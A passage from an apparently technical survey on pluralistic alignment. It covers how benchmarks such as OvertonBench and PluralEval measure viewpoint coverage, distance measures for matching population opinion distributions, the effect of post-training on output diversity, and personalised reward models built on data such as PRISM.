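| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
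| Llama 3.2 3B, instructed | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructed | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Community models, merged | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, instructed | 39.2 | 0.441 |

On Fu and colleagues' own test, the trained models beat everything else, including GPT-5.4. But that test comes from the same dataset as the training examples, so the models had been trained on perspectives in the same style. On OvertonBench, the gains from training shrink to between 0.03 and 0.09, and GPT-5.4 scores higher than the trained models. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model nearly matches it, which is useful for anyone who has to keep running costs low. Although the researchers call the reference perspectives "human reference perspectives", a language model wrote them, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they may favour the values of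 majority groups.

### Coverage and validity

Two numbers describe how well a response presents the range. Let O_H be the set of views that people support or find defensible, and O_M the set of views in the model's response. Wu and Bodhwani define

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|.

Coverage and validity both count the views in the response that people actually hold. Coverage divides that count by the number of views people hold, and validity divides it by the number of views in the response. If people hold six views on a question and a response lists five, four of which are among the six, coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, and validity is 4/5, or 0.80. The response leaves out two views and includes one that nobody holds.

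A response can easily score high on coverage or validity alone. If people hold six views on a question, a response that lists all six along with six others has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. A response that gives only the most popular view has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 0.17. Duplicates distort both scores, so an evaluator must merge paraphrases first.

Researchers mostly measure coverage. The tests of the community models and of OP-GRPO measured how much of a reference list of views the responses contained. Neither took off marks for views outside the list, and the leading benchmark doesn't penalise such views either.

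### OvertonBench

That benchmark is OvertonBench, from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It counts a viewpoint as covered if the people who hold it feel that the response represents them. The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and chose 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 concern everyday values, such as whether piracy is theft or whether children should look after their parents in old age.

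Each participant answered three questions. For each question, participants wrote a short answer, then rated responses from eight models from 1 to 5 on how well each response represented their perspective. They then voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten answers by other participants.

A clustering program, adapted from the Polis system for online public consultation, groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. This way, the researchers don't need a language model to decide which opinions are the same. The groups appear to be real, because members approved of each other's answers 85% of the time and of outsiders' answers 49% of the time. A response covers a viewpoint if the group gives it an average rating of at least 4, which means "mostly represented". A response's coverage is the share of groups it covers, and a model's OvertonScore is its average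 coverage over all the questions.

The eight models' average score was 0.39 after adjusting for question difficulty. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 0.417, and Gemma 3 27B lowest, at 0.350. Only Gemma's score differed from the average by more than chance would explain. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covers it gives a score of 0.687. This is a rough ceiling for the sample-and-merge method with these models, and nearly a third of the viewpoints appear in none of their responses.

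The average hides large differences between subjects. The OpenAI model o4-mini did best on the political questions, with a score of 0.358, but second worst on everyday values. DeepSeek V3 came first on everyday values and last on the political questions.

The plain score counts every viewpoint equally, however many people hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a weighted score, which adds up the shares of participants in the covered groups. They illustrate the difference with a question about gun control, on which participants formed six groups. One group, with about 61% of participants, wants stricter laws to reduce violence. Another, with about 5%, wants some regulation but affirms the right to bear arms. A response that represents only these two groups gets a plain score of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted score of about 0.66. o4-mini received these scores on the question, and the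 other seven models scored zero.

A response that gave each side a fair paragraph would still score zero if every group rated it 3.9. A group can also count as uncovered when most of its members are satisfied, since ratings of 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1 average 3.8. When the researchers lowered the threshold as far as 3.6, the top three models stayed the same, although the full ranking shifted somewhat.

The weighted scores averaged 0.48. A hypothetical response that fully represented the largest group on each question and nobody else would score 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3, at 0.530, did better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that members of a large group agree less about whether a response represents them, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Hedging may also lower scores, because someone who finds her view in one of four paragraphs may not feel "mostly represented".

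Small groups are a more serious difficulty. With 1,208 people taking three questions each, every question has about 60 participants, and the program divided them into as many as 19 groups. On the question about Russia as an ally, three models covered four of the eight viewpoints, for a plain score of 0.5. But each of those four viewpoints came from a single person, so the weighted score was 0.068 (four people out of 59), and the models failed to represent the other 93% of participants. A lone participant may well speak for millions of Americans, but one person's votes are weak evidence of that. The plain and weighted scores therefore need to be read together.

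### Why broad answers can look slanted

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with political slant, using an earlier study in which Americans judged which of two responses leaned further towards one party. Across the seven models and 15 questions the studies shared, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). The model o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and ranked second most slanted in the earlier study.

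The two measures reward different responses. A vague, centrist paragraph about gun control seems neutral and offends nobody, but neither a hunter nor the parent of a shooting victim would recognise their own view in it. Both could recognise their views in a response that states several positions with conviction. However, a reader looking for bias could also find something to object to in that response, especially when it is shown beside a bland one.

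That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only seven models, unrelated scores would produce a correlation this strong more than a third of the time. The balanced responses that Stray and colleagues tested pleased both sides almost equally, so a broad response can also seem fair.

### Automated judges and newer models

The eight models date from late 2024 and 2025, and repeating the survey for every new model would be slow and expensive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the ratings. For each prediction, they gave Gemini the participant's written answer and her ratings of other responses to the same question. Gemini's predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for simply averaging her other ratings.

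The researchers report that the automated scores correlate at 0.88 with the human ranking of models. That figure overstates how well the judge matches people, because they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time and left the other seven with their human scores. Ranking all eight by their predicted scores, which the researchers also published, gives a correlation of only about 0.26. Most of the drop comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people placed seventh and Gemini placed first. The figures support using the judge as a cheap first filter before a study with people, as the researchers recommend, but not for anything more.

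With this judge they scored three newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.348 and GPT-5.1 got 0.327, both a little below o4-mini at 0.362, and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188, the lowest of all eleven models. These scores suggest that coverage does not improve automatically as models become more capable. Fu and colleagues report 0.441 for GPT-5.4, but that score comes from all 60 questions, a different judge and an explicit instruction to give several perspectives, so it does not show a rising trend. GPT-5.4 is also no longer a leading model.

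An automated judge also cannot find a view that the original participants never expressed. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking judges against people, especially on perspectives the judges are unlikely to know. They also propose putting the same questions to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group finds defensible. A developer in Brazil could then measure coverage of Brazilian views, which is not possible with OvertonBench because its participants are American.

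### Taking the viewpoints from public discussion

Survey participants write only what they think of in a few minutes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses arguments people were already having, collected in WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 Reddit discussion threads. Its method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into single claims, groups those that make the same point, and counts how many groups a model's response covers.

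Coverage fell when users revealed their own beliefs. Real users often say what they think, so a tester who asks only neutral questions will overestimate the range of answers those users see. A sound test would ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with an opinion attached.

The paper's public peer reviews raise problems that affect the whole approach. One reviewer objected that a claim from a few commenters counts for nearly as much as a very popular one. Mundada and colleagues replied that they follow the field's usual definition, under which a view is either in the window or not. The reviewer also noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit. The area chair asked for evidence that people find higher-scoring responses more pluralistic, and for a check on the automatic matching of claims. The researchers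 said that people had since checked the matching.

OvertonBench's survey participants resemble the US population, but there are only about 60 per question. PluralEval's Reddit threads can include arguments that a small sample would miss, but the commenters don't represent any particular population. Any collection of this kind also risks including noise. Nie and colleagues, who also drew on Reddit, warn that loosely related comments can end up in their texts. A developer could use discussions to propose viewpoints and then ask a representative sample which ones they hold or find defensible.

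### Length, effort and evasion

Coverage scores don't account for the reader's time. Adding another view to a response can raise its score but never lower it. Six views at 60 words each take about a minute and a half to read, which is reasonable for someone writing an essay on car-free streets but too long for someone who asked in passing.

When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for uniqueness, the 3-billion-parameter model's responses kept getting longer, while with the reward their length levelled off. The extra length did not raise the score. On situations with five reference perspectives, the model trained without the reward scored 53.9 and the one trained with it scored 54.6. When uniqueness counted as much as coverage, the score fell to 43.7. Untrained models that were only given an instruction also wrote much longer responses than the trained ones, and covered less. Up to a point,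 then, a developer can ask for brevity without giving up range.

Even a short list of perspectives can leave the user without a useful answer. If a parent asks how strict to be with her teenager, one neutral sentence on each of six schools of parenting does little to help her decide. Fu and colleagues hold that a set of perspectives should also show when each one applies, its trade-offs and how uncertain it is. For the parent, that could mean explaining which approach suits a child who has broken a curfew once and which suits a child who breaks it every week, then asking which describes her teenager. The response should also state which parts of the question evidence has settled, or the list will create false balance.

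Whether a developer notices an evasive list depends on the test. A program that checks whether a response mentions each view will give full marks to six half-sentences. People who hold those views are harder to satisfy, and probably won't rate a response 4 out of 5 unless it includes a reason they would give themselves. But they are rating whether the response represents what they already think. An undecided reader has no view to look for, and neither OvertonBench nor PluralEval measures whether the response helped her make up her mind.

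## Matching how often people in a population hold each view

Coverage scores mostly count a view as present or absent. Matching the distribution is stricter, because each answer must also appear as often as people in the reference population give it. If residents split 50/30/20 over car-free streets, the system's answers should split the same way, and a developer needs a way to measure how far they are from that split.

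### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure is total variation. For model shares P and human shares Q,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. The result is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match people's. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

The total variation distance between a model's predictions and people's answers can be small even when the model makes a serious omission, as Wu and Bodhwani show with a three-answer question. Suppose people choose the answers in the proportions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0). The distance is only 0.1, because a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose.

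Jensen–Shannon divergence is more sensitive to missing answers. It compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y)).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1. The prediction (0.7, 0.3, 0), which drops the third answer, scores 0.057. The prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has the same total variation, 0.1, but keeps all three answers and scores 0.010. Even 0.057 looks like a good result, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for dropped answers. Some researchers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.24 for the first prediction.

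Neither measure accounts for the order of the answers. On a scale from "very important" to "not at all important", moving a person one step counts as much as moving her the whole way. Researchers who care about the difference use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which multiplies each share of people moved by how far it moves.

A distance measured on a whole population also misses errors that cancel out between its groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people say yes and one in which 20% do. If a model swaps the two rates, the total variation is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group.

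### Three ways to read a model's answers

Before measuring any distance, the tester has to find the model's distribution. She can read the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and "C" as the next piece of text. She can ask the model for a run of 30 answers, as if from 30 people. Or she can ask it to state the percentages.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the three methods. They first told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate flipping it. The models' token probabilities were far from the odds they had been given, while their runs of 30 flips and stated percentages were much closer. The researchers then asked models to simulate groups such as Democrats or Republicans on questions about politics, cultural values and books. The table gives the average total variation between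 GPT-4's simulated answers and the real groups' answers.

| Reading | Distance (TV) |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Token probabilities, flattened by a temperature adjustment | 0.273 |
| A run of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for every answer (no model) | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did worse than a guess that gives every answer an equal share when measured by its raw token probabilities, but considerably better than that guess when measured by the percentages it stated.

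The readings differ because they measure different abilities. Token probabilities determine what a user gets from a single question, and they tend to concentrate on one or two answers. Asking the same question 30 separate times samples from those probabilities, so it gives similar results. When the model generates 30 answers in a single run, each answer depends on the earlier ones, which lets the model balance the set. A stated percentage is a claim about the population, which the model can make without producing varied answers.

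These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the choice of how to measure a model's distribution of answers still matters. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages because they did best in this comparison. This test can show that a system describes a population accurately, but the developer still needs to show that its replies match the description. One way to make them match is to have the model state the percentages and use an ordinary random-number generator to pick the answer accordingly.

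Small samples also add error. When Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers from the true human distribution, their average distance from it was 0.115. A perfect model tested with 30 answers would therefore appear slightly worse than the one that left out a tenth of the population.

### Whether training narrows the answers

In theory, preference training can turn a 60/40 split among raters into a 98/2 split in the model's output. Most measurements of real models show that training does narrow the distribution of answers, though preference training is not always the main cause.

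Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries and had them answer six questions as those people. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the respondents' answers. The ideal ratio is 1, which means that both vary equally. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22 before any post-training, so its answers varied more than the respondents' did. After supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample responses, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. The preference training that followed changed the ratio little.

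Training a model further on survey answers made its answers more accurate but even less varied. The most accurate model predicted 57.9% of individual answers correctly, but its answers had only half the spread of people's answers, and only 11% of it for Nigeria. A high accuracy score doesn't require varied answers, since always giving a country's most common answer to each question would score 63.2% with no spread. Raising the temperature to 1.0 did not help, because the model's probabilities were so concentrated that only 3.7% of its answers changed.

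Removing safety alignment affects models differently. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested versions of two models with their safety alignment removed. The spread of one model's answers relative to people's rose from 0.85 to 0.90, as expected if alignment narrows the spread, but the other's fell from 0.67 to 0.45. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on the specific model being used.

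In a 2024 reply, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett accept that separate responses become more alike, but dispute that anything useful is lost. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. On 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, the base model's responses averaged 37 words and mostly took one side, while the chat model's averaged 412 words and mostly gave both sides. On a second set of open-ended questions, material that appeared only in the base model's responses tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues concluded that training had filtered out poor responses and gathered the rest into longer single answers. Such a model would be bad at matching how often people hold each view, but might be good at presenting the range of views.

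Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. On tasks with checkable answers, they separated the loss of wrong answers from a narrowing among right ones, and found that both sides of the argument were partly right. When they counted only correct outputs, 83% of the diversity loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test.

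Questions about values have no answer key, so nobody can separate the losses there in the same way. Those losses were also among the largest. On prompts from PRISM, variety in meaning fell by 78% in the line of models trained to reason step by step, which had learned from the outputs of just two other models. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell which views disappeared, because their main measure compares whole responses with one another. By that measure, 16 long, even-handed answers would look uniform however many views each contained. OvertonBench measures the views within single responses, and the average model covered only 0.39 of people's viewpoints. Longer answers may contain more views than short ones, but they still leave out most of the views people hold.

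A narrow default would matter less if users could always ask for another view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at choosing the other side when told to. On most of the questions where they failed, they also failed to recognise which answer belonged to which side. A little extra training on recognising both sides raised one model's success at following instructions from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. This suggests the two abilities are linked, but does not establish that losing one caused the loss of the other. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment shows how models can lose the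 ability to give another view, but not how much of it commercial chatbots have lost.

### Getting the proportions from prompts

A system can't match a distribution if some of the views never appear in its output. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested simple ways to widen the range of answers, using seven models and 100 questions from real chats. Most of the gain came from giving the model a one-sentence role, such as an elementary school teacher, and changing the role from call to call. Adding age, race and location did not reliably widen the range, and on some models narrowed it. Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. A set of 20 invented roles adds variety, but it isn't a sample of a real population, so the answers don't show how common each view is.

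Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, take the make-up of the population from public statistics. Their method needs no survey answers and no retraining, and has three stages:

1. The system divides a country into groups by age and gender, plus whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a model judges relevant to the question. It estimates each group's size by multiplying the separate shares, and removes implausible combinations.
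2. For each group, a model writes a typical persona and then several different perspectives that people in that group might hold.
3. A model answers the question from each perspective, giving a probability for each option. The system averages these within each group and then across groups.

Multiplying the shares gives a rough approximation. If 20% of a country is over 65 and 30% has a degree, this gives 6% in both categories, but in many countries the true figure is lower because older people are less likely to have degrees.

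The researchers tested the method on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results, with 28,763 pairings of a country and a question. Across four small open models and two sets of questions, the method's Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Feng and colleagues' community models. With Qwen3-14B, the distance on the full set was 0.276, compared with 0.337 for the community models.

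Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size. This is surprising, because a real population's overall figures depend on the size of each group. Wu and colleagues found that errors were larger for the groups with more weight, so equal weighting probably helps by reducing the influence of the worst estimates. That doesn't make it fairer, since splitting a group in two would double its influence.

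### Training on distributions

Where survey results exist, a developer can train a model on them. In 2025, Cao and colleagues did this by adjusting a model until its probabilities for the answer options approached the survey shares. Wu and colleagues tested the method on questions left out of training. With Mistral-7B, its distance was 0.217, better than Demographic Pluralism's 0.292. With Qwen2.5-7B, its distance was 0.539, worse than the 0.394 from asking the model to answer for the country. Demographic Pluralism stayed between 0.270 and 0.292 on all four models. Survey training can give the best result or the worst, so a developer needs to test each trained model on held-out questions.

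In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) train on a much wider mix of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks consist of one person's survey answers, others of poems in a set form or draws from a random process. Each training example opens with a description, followed by many outputs in random order, and the model is trained to predict only the outputs. It has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over the plausible outputs according to how often each occurs. Predicting the later outputs teaches it to adjust those probabilities as it learns more about the person or process.

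The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from real answers on GlobalOpinionQA. (These figures are not square roots, so they can't be compared directly with the distances above.)

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across 21 pairings of a model and a dataset, Spectrum Tuning matched the target better than the base model in 10, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The method can also undo narrowing that has already happened. When the researchers started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models, the average divergence was the same, 0.069, compared with 0.228 for instruction-tuned models without the extra training. The clearer gain over base models is in usability. Base models put only about half their probability on valid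 answers, while Spectrum-Tuned models put more than 90% there. But Spectrum-Tuned models are not built for chat and often ignored requests such as "in five words", which would matter in a chatbot but hardly matters in a simulated survey.

Both methods need examples of the distribution. Developers who have only raters' choices between responses could use the method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which replaces the single reward model with a set of them. The set is calibrated if, for any two responses, the share of reward models that favour the first equals the share of raters who do. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, for example, six out of ten reward models should too. Each reward model then produces its own version of the chatbot. The paper proves that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average error allowed,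 so halving the error takes about twice as many. It also proves that a set can stay nearly calibrated without extreme outliers. This helps developers exclude unreasonable views, but it also means that a small minority's views can be lost while the average error stays low, as with total variation.

Dierking and colleagues keep the single reward model and let the developer choose the shares. Training then maximises reward while penalising distance from the chosen target q. If ordinary training would give perspective s the share p(s), the best share under the penalty is proportional to

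p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α,

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). Suppose ordinary training gives 98/2 and the target is 60/40. With α at 0.5 the result is about 90/10, and with α at 0.9 it is 68/32. A weak penalty therefore recovers little of the minority's share. The practical version of the method has had only a preliminary test, in which it moved a model's answers on one cultural dimension closer to the target while training rewarded a particular side on another.

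### Keeping raters' disagreement in the data

All of these methods depend on records of disagreement, which developers often delete by taking a majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of deleting them in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026). They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts, and raters disagreed about 85% of them. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, treating disagreement in five ways.

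| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only cases of full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which also merges them into one number, worked about as well as keeping them all. The benefit may therefore come more from using how strongly people felt, which a majority vote discards, than from preserving minority views. The full-agreement version also had far fewer examples to learn from. The study measured toxicity, so it gives a reason to keep individual ratings but no evidence that doing so makes a model's answers match a population's.

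### Surveys and chats

Matching suits survey simulation, because the aim is to estimate how many people hold each view. A ministry testing the wording of a question on car-free streets, or checking which groups might object to a draft policy, needs to know what share of people would be opposed, say 20%, and a summary of all the views would not give that figure. Simulations are most tempting where real surveys are scarce, but the Nigerian result suggests that models may be least reliable in some of those places. A simulation can help to plan a survey, but a decision that depends on the percentages still needs real respondents.

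In a chat, the same behaviour is hard to defend. Each user sees only one randomly drawn answer, which isn't especially likely to match her own view. In the car-free streets case, a random reply would match a resident's view with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. A system that always gave the most popular answer would match the views of 50% of residents. A parent who asked twice how strict to be with her teenager might also get opposite advice, even if nothing in her situation had changed.

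A model that matches a population's views would also express its common prejudices in proportion. If 15% of the population holds a demeaning belief about a minority, the model expresses that belief in 15% of its replies to the relevant question, including replies to members of that minority. A developer can screen the belief out, but the distribution of the model's answers then differs from the population's by a total variation distance of at least 0.15. The developer should disclose that they put a judgment about acceptable answers ahead of the match.

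The best argument for matching in a chat is that a model with one default pushes people the same way across millions of conversations, whereas varied replies do not. This variety could help a research community whose members would otherwise all pursue the same idea. Dierking and colleagues suggest varying the model's stance across different prompts that touch on a value, instead of across repetitions of one request. The model could then lean towards individualism in some conversations and collectivism in others while giving a consistent answer to someone who repeats a question, but each user would still see only one side of her own question.

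A chatbot can report the distribution in words instead of giving each user one view at random. For example, it can say that about half of residents want more car-free streets, three in ten want exemptions, and two in ten want no change. This gives every user the same information and doesn't present a common belief as the system's own advice. The figures should come from a real survey where one exists, because GPT-4 misplaced nearly a quarter of the probability even when it stated percentages, the most accurate way of getting its estimates.

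## Tailoring the answer to one person

A system that reports how many residents hold each view gives everyone the same answer. To tailor its answer to the person asking, it needs information about that person and a way to use it.

### From instructions to fine-tuning

The simplest method is an explicit instruction from the user. She writes "be brief, and don't assume I'm religious", and the software adds this to the model's input in every conversation. She knows exactly what the system has on record, but she has to know what she wants and put it into words.

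A stored profile enters the model's input in the same way, but the user may not have written it. It might list her age and job, or include a model's summary of her past conversations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues tried both in *PRISM-X* (2026). Their demographic profiles averaged 175 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the profiles with summaries averaged 581.

A memory system keeps adding to its record of the user. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) imitated ChatGPT's memory by having a model write one to five insights about a user after each interaction and including them all in later prompts. Once the record is long, a system can retrieve only the relevant memories. For a question about car-free streets, it might retrieve the fact that the user drives her disabled father to hospital, but not her favourite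 recipes.

These methods leave the model unchanged. A developer can also train a reward model whose scores depend on the user, then use it to choose between candidate responses or to train the chatbot. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, variational preference learning (VPL). An encoder turns a few of the user's comparisons into a short list of numbers, z, and the reward model computes r(x, y, z), the score for response y to prompt x. The encoder also estimates how uncertain z is, so the system can ask the user to compare the responses that would reduce the uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed. PAL, a related method, describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users.

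*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the reward model write a description of the user and a scoring guide for the situation before it scores anything. The same person can then get short answers while driving and livelier ones in a casual chat.

The most intensive method is to fine-tune some of the model's parameters for each user. With only about 20 comparisons per person, the model easily fits quirks of those comparisons instead of the person's preferences. *EXACT* (2026) tested reward models fine-tuned for each of ten users. They predicted preferences with 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% accuracy on three base models, compared with 50% for guessing.

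In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues compromised by fine-tuning one model for everyone and giving each user ten "soft tokens", which are learned vectors placed before the prompt as if they were words. Each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, so only the weights have to be learned from that user's own data.

### One method, step by step

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply the same idea to the reward model. User i's reward for response y to question x is

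r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + w_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y).

The φ functions are scorers that all users share, and the weights w belong to this user. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into the predicted chance that she prefers one response to the other. After she makes a pick, the system adjusts her weights to make that pick more likely:

w ← w + α(1 − p)d,

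where p is the chance the system gave to the pick she made, d lists how much higher the chosen response scored on each φ, and α sets the step size.

Suppose a parent asks how strict to be with her teenager, and there are two scorers, one for directness and one for warmth. Both her weights start at 1. Response A scores 1 for directness and 0 for warmth, and B scores the reverse, so their rewards are equal and the predicted chance that she picks B is 50%. She picks B. With α = 1, her weights become 0.5 for directness and 1.5 for warmth, and the predicted chance rises to 73%. If she picks B again, the weights become 0.23 and 1.77 and the chance rises to 82%.

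But she may have picked B because it was shorter, in which case the system has drawn the wrong conclusion. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of preference attribution. Comparisons that vary length and warmth separately would solve it, but they take more of her time. The mistake is also hard to notice in practice, because the shared scorers are learned from data and have no names like "warmth".

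Because each user supplies so few comparisons, the starting weights matter a lot. Cai and colleagues choose them through meta-learning across many users. For each user, the system adapts the weights using some of the comparisons and measures the error on the rest. It then revises the starting weights and the scorers to reduce that error. Users with the largest errors count for more in training, so that the system also works for people with unusual preferences.

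### What individual feedback reveals

Any such method needs data that records who preferred what. The best-known source is PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then talked with 21 models and rated up to four responses to each opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they didn't see. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset in which the same user numerically rates several responses to one prompt and also fills in a survey of preferences.

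The ratings show wide disagreement. *PEARL* measured how much users' average ratings varied for each of the 21 models, and the standard deviation was above 13 points even for the model people agreed about most. Part of that spread comes from participants asking different questions and some people rating everything generously, rather than from differences in taste. Comparing one person's ratings of several responses to the same prompt removes both problems, but leaves only about 19.5 comparisons per person on average, according to *EXACT*. The participants are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking.

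Preferences that people state in their own words seem to last. In 2025, 530 of the participants returned for the *PRISM-X* experiment and reread what they had written two years earlier. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Nearly half edited the text when offered the chance, but most changes were small.

### Labels, past judgments and written profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of information about a person: demographic details, past ratings, and a value profile, which is a plain-language description of the person's values. One model writes the profile from some of the person's ratings, and a second model uses it to predict the others. In one example, the second model predicts whether a person would rate choosing not to get a vaccine as moral. It gives "immoral" a probability of 94%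 when the profile puts the collective good first, and "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stresses individual liberty.

The researchers measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error (log loss) for people who were not in the training data. If the error were 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with past ratings and 0.85 with a profile based on those ratings, the profile would preserve 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the ratings' predictive information. In the four large datasets they tested, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved over 70%. This figure is a share of the predictive information in past ratings, which may itself be modest, so it doesn't mean that 70% of predictions were right.

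Past ratings were the most informative, followed by profiles and then demographics. Demographics beat profiles only on OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, where they included political affiliation. They added little on the other datasets. In one of the four datasets, the "raters" are values, rights and duties instead of people, so only three provide evidence about real people. Results on the smaller datasets, including PRISM, were too noisy to rely on.

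Sorensen and colleagues then sorted the raters into groups, each described by a single value profile, and compared these with demographic groups.

| Ratings | Value groups | Best demographic grouping | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 2 | Country | Value groups |
| Hate speech | 4 | Religiosity | Value groups |
| Political opinions (OpinionQA) | 4 | Ideology | Value groups |

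On political opinions, the value groups partly matched ideology, since one consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. On toxicity, the two groups differed in how much offensive language they tolerated, and when the researchers used four groups, the demographic categories were spread almost evenly across them. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51% of the usable information about political opinions, and eight groups did roughly as well as a separate profile for each person. On hate speech, grouping lost much more information. For some subjects, then, a developer could offer a handful of versions instead of one per user, and would need to know far less about each person.

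Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on a sample of PRISM, with OpenAI's o3 model predicting which of two responses a user preferred.

| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Persona inferred by the model | 64.0% |
| User's written instructions | 64.2% |
| Persona, instructions and the user's ranking of qualities such as factuality | 66.2% |

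No single source adds as much as two percentage points. The instructions add slightly more than any other source, and they are also the easiest to get with the user's consent.

Users can read and correct written profiles, an advantage that the accuracy figures don't measure. They need to do this because the same ratings can fit several profiles. For example, someone who rates a rude joke as harmless may believe strongly in free speech or may just like rude jokes.

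### How accurately systems predict preferences

Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept the comparisons where automated judges disagreed. The table gives the share of users' choices that each method predicted with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The P-GenRM figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest from Ryan and colleagues.

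| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 52.8% | 53.7% |
| Demographics in the prompt | 54.1% | – |
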